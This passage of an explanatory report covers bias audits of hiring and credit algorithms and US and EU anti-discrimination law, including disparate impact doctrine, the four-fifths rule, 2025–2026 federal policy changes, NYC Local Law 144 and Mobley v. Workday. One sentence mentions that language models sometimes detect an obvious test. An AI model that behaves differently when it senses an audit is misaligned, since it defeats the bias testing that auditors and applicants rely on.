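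If the signal is noisier for one group, the firm may be able to buy a better one. If the errors were independent, testing every B applicant four times and averaging the results would cut the noise to the level for A and eliminate the gap between the groups. Testing only the B applicants near the cutoff this way would cost less and bring much of the benefit. But testing one group more often also puts an extra burden on its members.

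An auditor should also test each job, branch or program separately, since pooled figures hid large gaps in the pymetrics data. Discrimination also varies between employers. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. The effect of noise depends on how selective an employer is, so results for one employer may not hold for a more or less selective one.

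The auditor can then ask whether a model with more information would be both fairer and more accurate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem suggests that such a model often exists when the current one is very simple. But more information doesn't always narrow the gap, as Fuster and colleagues found with mortgages, so the auditor has to build the new model to find out, and take into account the cost of the extra data.

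Rules that require simple models should get the same check. A regulator could let a firm use a more complex model if the firm shows how much accuracy each group would lose under the simple one.

Finally, an audit should test the system as people use it. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a dispute over Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80% instead of the 99% Amazon recommended for public safety. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting, so police departments were likely to use it too.

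People may also depart from what a program recommends, so a fair score can lead to unfair decisions. The CCC report cites an online experiment by Green and Chen in which participants were more likely to raise a program's risk estimate when the defendant was Black.

### Whether algorithms are easier to examine than people

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. A recruiter who discriminates may lie about it or not realize it. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and run the decision again, as many times as necessary. The investigator can also examine the data that went into the algorithm and the outcome it was built to predict.

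"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes between the screener, which scores each applicant, and the trainer, the program that builds the screener from data. It may be impossible to tell what a screener will do by reading its code, but an investigator can still examine the choices people made in setting up the trainer. If a firm set the trainer to predict sales revenue, for example, the investigator can ask whether that was a reasonable goal and whether some staff had better sales territories than others.

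They also think that better predictions could help disadvantaged groups directly. In a simulation of bail decisions in New York, using an algorithm could have cut the number of people jailed by 42% without increasing crime. Black and Hispanic defendants would have benefited most, because they make up nine-tenths of those in jail.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues stress that all this depends on firms keeping the training data and other records and letting investigators use them. Without rules requiring this, they say, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Even the researchers who studied pymetrics couldn't see how the company had developed its models, and an applicant who suspects discrimination usually has far less information than they did.

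The CCC report raises the problem of accountability as well as the scale of a program's errors. It can be unclear who is responsible for a program's predictions, or how someone can appeal them or add a fact that the program's designers left out.

The argument also fits some algorithms better than others. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues had in mind models that learn from a firm's records to predict a stated outcome. A general-purpose language model is trained on a huge amount of text, mostly unrelated to hiring, so its training goal does little to explain why it ranks one applicant above another. An investigator can still rerun it with a different name, which is impossible with a person, although such models sometimes detect an obvious test. The argument is therefore strongest for repeated experiments on a fixed program, and weaker for explaining the program's behavior.

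The table matches the main causes of unequal treatment with the tests most likely to reveal them and possible remedies.

| Mechanism | Test that reveals it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of a group | Outcomes of borderline cases; a name-swap gap that remains when applications contain much more information | Hide group membership; take the decision away from the person responsible |
| Accurate guesses from group averages | A name-swap gap that nearly disappears with more information, where beliefs about the groups match the records | Better information about individuals |
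| False beliefs about a group | Comparing what decision-makers believe with how the groups actually perform | Accurate figures on each group; more feedback |
| Noisier signals for a group | Accuracy by group; repeat tests; chances of selection at equal quality | A better test, or more tests near the bar |
| Less attention to a group | Records of what decision-makers opened, read and asked for | Reveal group membership later; make reading cheaper; reduce workloads |
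| Too little experience with a group | Accepting some people at random from groups the firm rarely selects | A bonus for uncertain candidates |
| A rule that is too simple | Comparison with a model that uses more information | Add the facts that best distinguish people whom the rule lumps together |
| A proxy or a badly chosen target | Refitting the model without the variable, or with another target | Drop the variable or change the target |
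| Discrimination at another stage | An iterated audit | Fix the stage where the gap begins |

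## What the law forbids and requires to be tested

An auditor may find that a firm's guesses about a group are accurate, but accuracy is usually no defense in court if the firm used a protected attribute to make them.

### Accurate averages

The leading American case, *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), is about pensions. The department had 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. Because its mortality tables showed that the women would live a few years longer on average and so collect more monthly payments, it required them to contribute 14.84% more to the pension fund than comparable men. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

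Nobody disputed the averages, but Title VII protects individuals, and many of the women would take home smaller paychecks for years and still die sooner than the average man. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disqualify someone to whom it doesn't apply. It rejected the department's argument that it was charging for longevity rather than sex, because many things affect how long a person lives and the department had looked only at sex.

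The department also argued that women's pensions did cost more. The Court answered that this argument might succeed if Title VII had a cost-justification defense, which it doesn't. An employer therefore can't use people's sex in place of information about them as individuals, even if it finds that information too expensive to collect.

Chief Justice Burger, dissenting, thought pensions were different from hiring because a woman can show that she is strong enough for heavy labor, but nobody can show in advance when they will die. This is a good objection to the idea that employers should simply find out more. The majority answered that insurance always makes some people subsidize others, as healthy employees do for sick ones, and that Congress had ruled out sorting people by sex.

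The Court didn't make the department refund the women, partly because back payments on this scale could ruin pension funds. It also left employers free to give each retiree an equal sum to buy a pension from an outside insurer, which Burger noted could still price by sex. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a person of a particular sex, religion or national origin, but none for race.

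*Judgment of the Court* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in the Test-Achats case, reached a similar result for insurance. An EU directive required equal premiums for men and women, but let countries permit differences based on accurate actuarial data. The Court struck down this exemption, effective December 21, 2012. Its reasoning was narrower than in Manhart. The directive's aim was equal treatment, and an exemption with no end date worked against that aim. The ruling covers only sex, so insurers may still use age. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, they may also charge more for powerful cars, even if more men drive them, because engine size is itself a risk factor.

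### Rules that don't mention a group

American lawyers call what the pension fund did disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. A recruiter who rejects résumés because of the names on them is also engaging in disparate treatment, even if the recruiter's statistics are accurate. Reading some résumés less carefully because of the applicants' names is, in principle, disparate treatment too, though an applicant would struggle to prove it without records of who read what.

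Disparate impact is the legal term for a neutral practice that falls more heavily on one group. It is the doctrine that reaches most rules for saving on information, such as skipping anyone with more than a year out of work. (If the employer adopted that rule in order to keep women out, it would be disparate treatment.)

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned this kind of shortcut. A power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

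The Justice Department's lawyers set out the three steps of a case in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

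Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the rule about time out of work rejects 100 of the men and 300 of the women. The pass rates are 90% for men and 70% for women, a ratio of 0.78. A woman who sues has to challenge the rule itself, because the Supreme Court held in 1989 that showing an imbalance in the workforce isn't enough. If the parts of the hiring process can't be separated, Title VII lets her challenge the whole process as one practice, which could matter for a program that combines hundreds of inputs. The employer might respond with records showing that people with long gaps did worse in the job.

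At the third step, she might propose that the employer ask the 400 rejected people why they were out of work. If asking costs $2 per person, the total is $800. The 1989 decision made cost relevant to whether an alternative is equally effective, so the cost of information can be a defense here, even though it is no defense to disparate treatment. But if the answers identify enough good workers to recover the $800, the employer has little reason to refuse.

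Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem suggests that a very simple rule often has an alternative that would help a plaintiff's case, though the court would also consider the cost of that alternative.

### The legal status of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, which bears on the first step, has less legal force than its fame suggests. It comes from enforcement guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and it does not appear in Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, acknowledges that it can issue binding regulations under that law only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Courts have questioned the 0.8 threshold since the 1980s.

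The rule has exceptions in both directions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruiting drive brought in unusual candidates. If an employer keeps no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact when the group is underrepresented in the job.

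The guidelines also contain a "bottom line" rule, under which the agencies usually won't examine the separate stages of a hiring process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. This rule only guides which cases the government brings. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a good overall result does not defeat a claim by a worker whom a discriminatory test eliminated.

An employer whose test has an adverse impact is supposed to validate it, usually with a study showing that it predicts or reflects job performance. The study should include a search for alternatives with less adverse impact. The employer therefore does much of the work of the third step, and is better placed to do it than a rejected applicant.

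### The dispute over disparate impact

Opponents of disparate-impact doctrine worry most about what employers do to avoid being sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates did better, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have lost such a suit.

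The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the doctrine itself pressures employers to hire by numbers, because nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group and hiring by numbers is the easiest way to stay out of court. It also objects to the cost of validation. The guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study comparing test scores with job performance. Employers may also be held responsible for gaps that arose in schools or elsewhere before anyone applied.

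In the earlier two-group screening example, an employer can face legal risk whether it uses separate cutoffs or a single one. Requiring a signal of 115 from group A and 124 from group B is disparate treatment if the groups are races or sexes, and the 1991 amendments forbid different cutoffs by group on employment tests. Requiring 115 from everyone produces an impact ratio of 0.62 against A, and majority groups can also bring disparate impact claims. If the firm retests applicants near the cutoff, it should include both groups, because retesting only B applicants would be disparate treatment.

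The main argument for the disparate-impact doctrine is that, without it, an employer could keep using a cheap and useless screen forever, as long as nobody intended harm. Intent is also hard to prove. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, Justice Kennedy wrote that they help counteract unconscious prejudice and disguised hostility. This argument is stronger for software because a program has no motives to uncover, although the people who set it up do.

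The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. On its reading:

- A practice passes the second step if it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumptively job related.
- The worker must show from the start that the practice itself caused the gap.
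- An alternative must be just as effective and no more costly, and the worker loses if the cost is reasonably debatable.

This would leave most of the information-saving rules in this report in place, since saving a recruiter's time is a valid purpose and asking for more information nearly always takes time or money. It would also put a heavy burden on applicants, who rarely know which rule led to their rejection.

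The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer with two equally accurate models might break the law by choosing one because it has the smaller racial gap, yet an employer can be penalized at the third step for refusing to adopt such an alternative. The concern about quotas is reasonable where better information is expensive, but less persuasive where an employer can cheaply improve its predictions and thereby narrow the gap.

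### What federal agencies have done

President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability on April 23, 2025. It directed federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money. In an opinion issued on June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional.

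Other agencies followed. The federal personnel office deleted references to the 1978 guidelines from its hiring regulations effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026), though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records in October. By then it had also sent its plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If the rescission becomes final, the four-fifths rule will no longer be in the EEOC's regulations, but courts could still consider the same ratio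 as evidence.

The EEOC also voted 2–1 in July to propose ending a requirement that companies with at least 100 employees report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten job categories, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The requirement dates from 1966. The EEOC argues that the reports are burdensome and unnecessary for enforcement. The reports don't count applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates, but they can help identify employers worth examining more closely.

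The disparate-impact doctrine remains law. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the June opinion isn't a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Age cases fall under a separate statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel did not address. An employer can still lose a suit brought by a rejected applicant, even if the EEOC doesn't pursue the case.

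### States, New York City and the European Union

In September 2026, however, fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance stating that disparate-impact liability remains valid under state and federal law, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Under California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

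New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice before using the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that gives scores, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 60% of men and 45% of women do, the women's ratio is 0.75. The law requires the employer to publish the ratios but sets no passing mark. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or check whether the scores predict performance. It can also pool data from several employers. The pymetrics records show how much this pooling can hide.

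Enforcement was weak at first. In December 2025, state auditors called the city's approach "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. Mills reports that the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine training data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, document how accurate the systems are, and design them so that people can oversee them. Developers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Lenders that use credit scoring must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. But the Act doesn't define how large a gap between groups is too large. These duties were originally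 due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case is against Workday, which supplies hiring software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. They also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have signaled his race. Workday disputes the claim about training and says its tools assess only qualifications, according to BIN's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*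 (2026).

Title VII mainly regulates employers, and Workday wasn't Mobley's prospective employer. Workday argues that its customers decide how to sort and reject applicants. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of the work of rejecting candidates to its software. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed but dismissed those of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group.

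In June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims that Workday had challenged. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports her ruling that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state if Workday directed the screening from its California headquarters. She also allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

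In these rulings, the court decided only which claims can go forward. It hasn't found that Workday's tools discriminate. To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs will still have to show that a particular practice caused a gap between groups, which may be difficult if each employer configures the software differently. The same differences could make it hard to treat all the applicants as one class. On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class, and the hearing is set for March 9, 2027.
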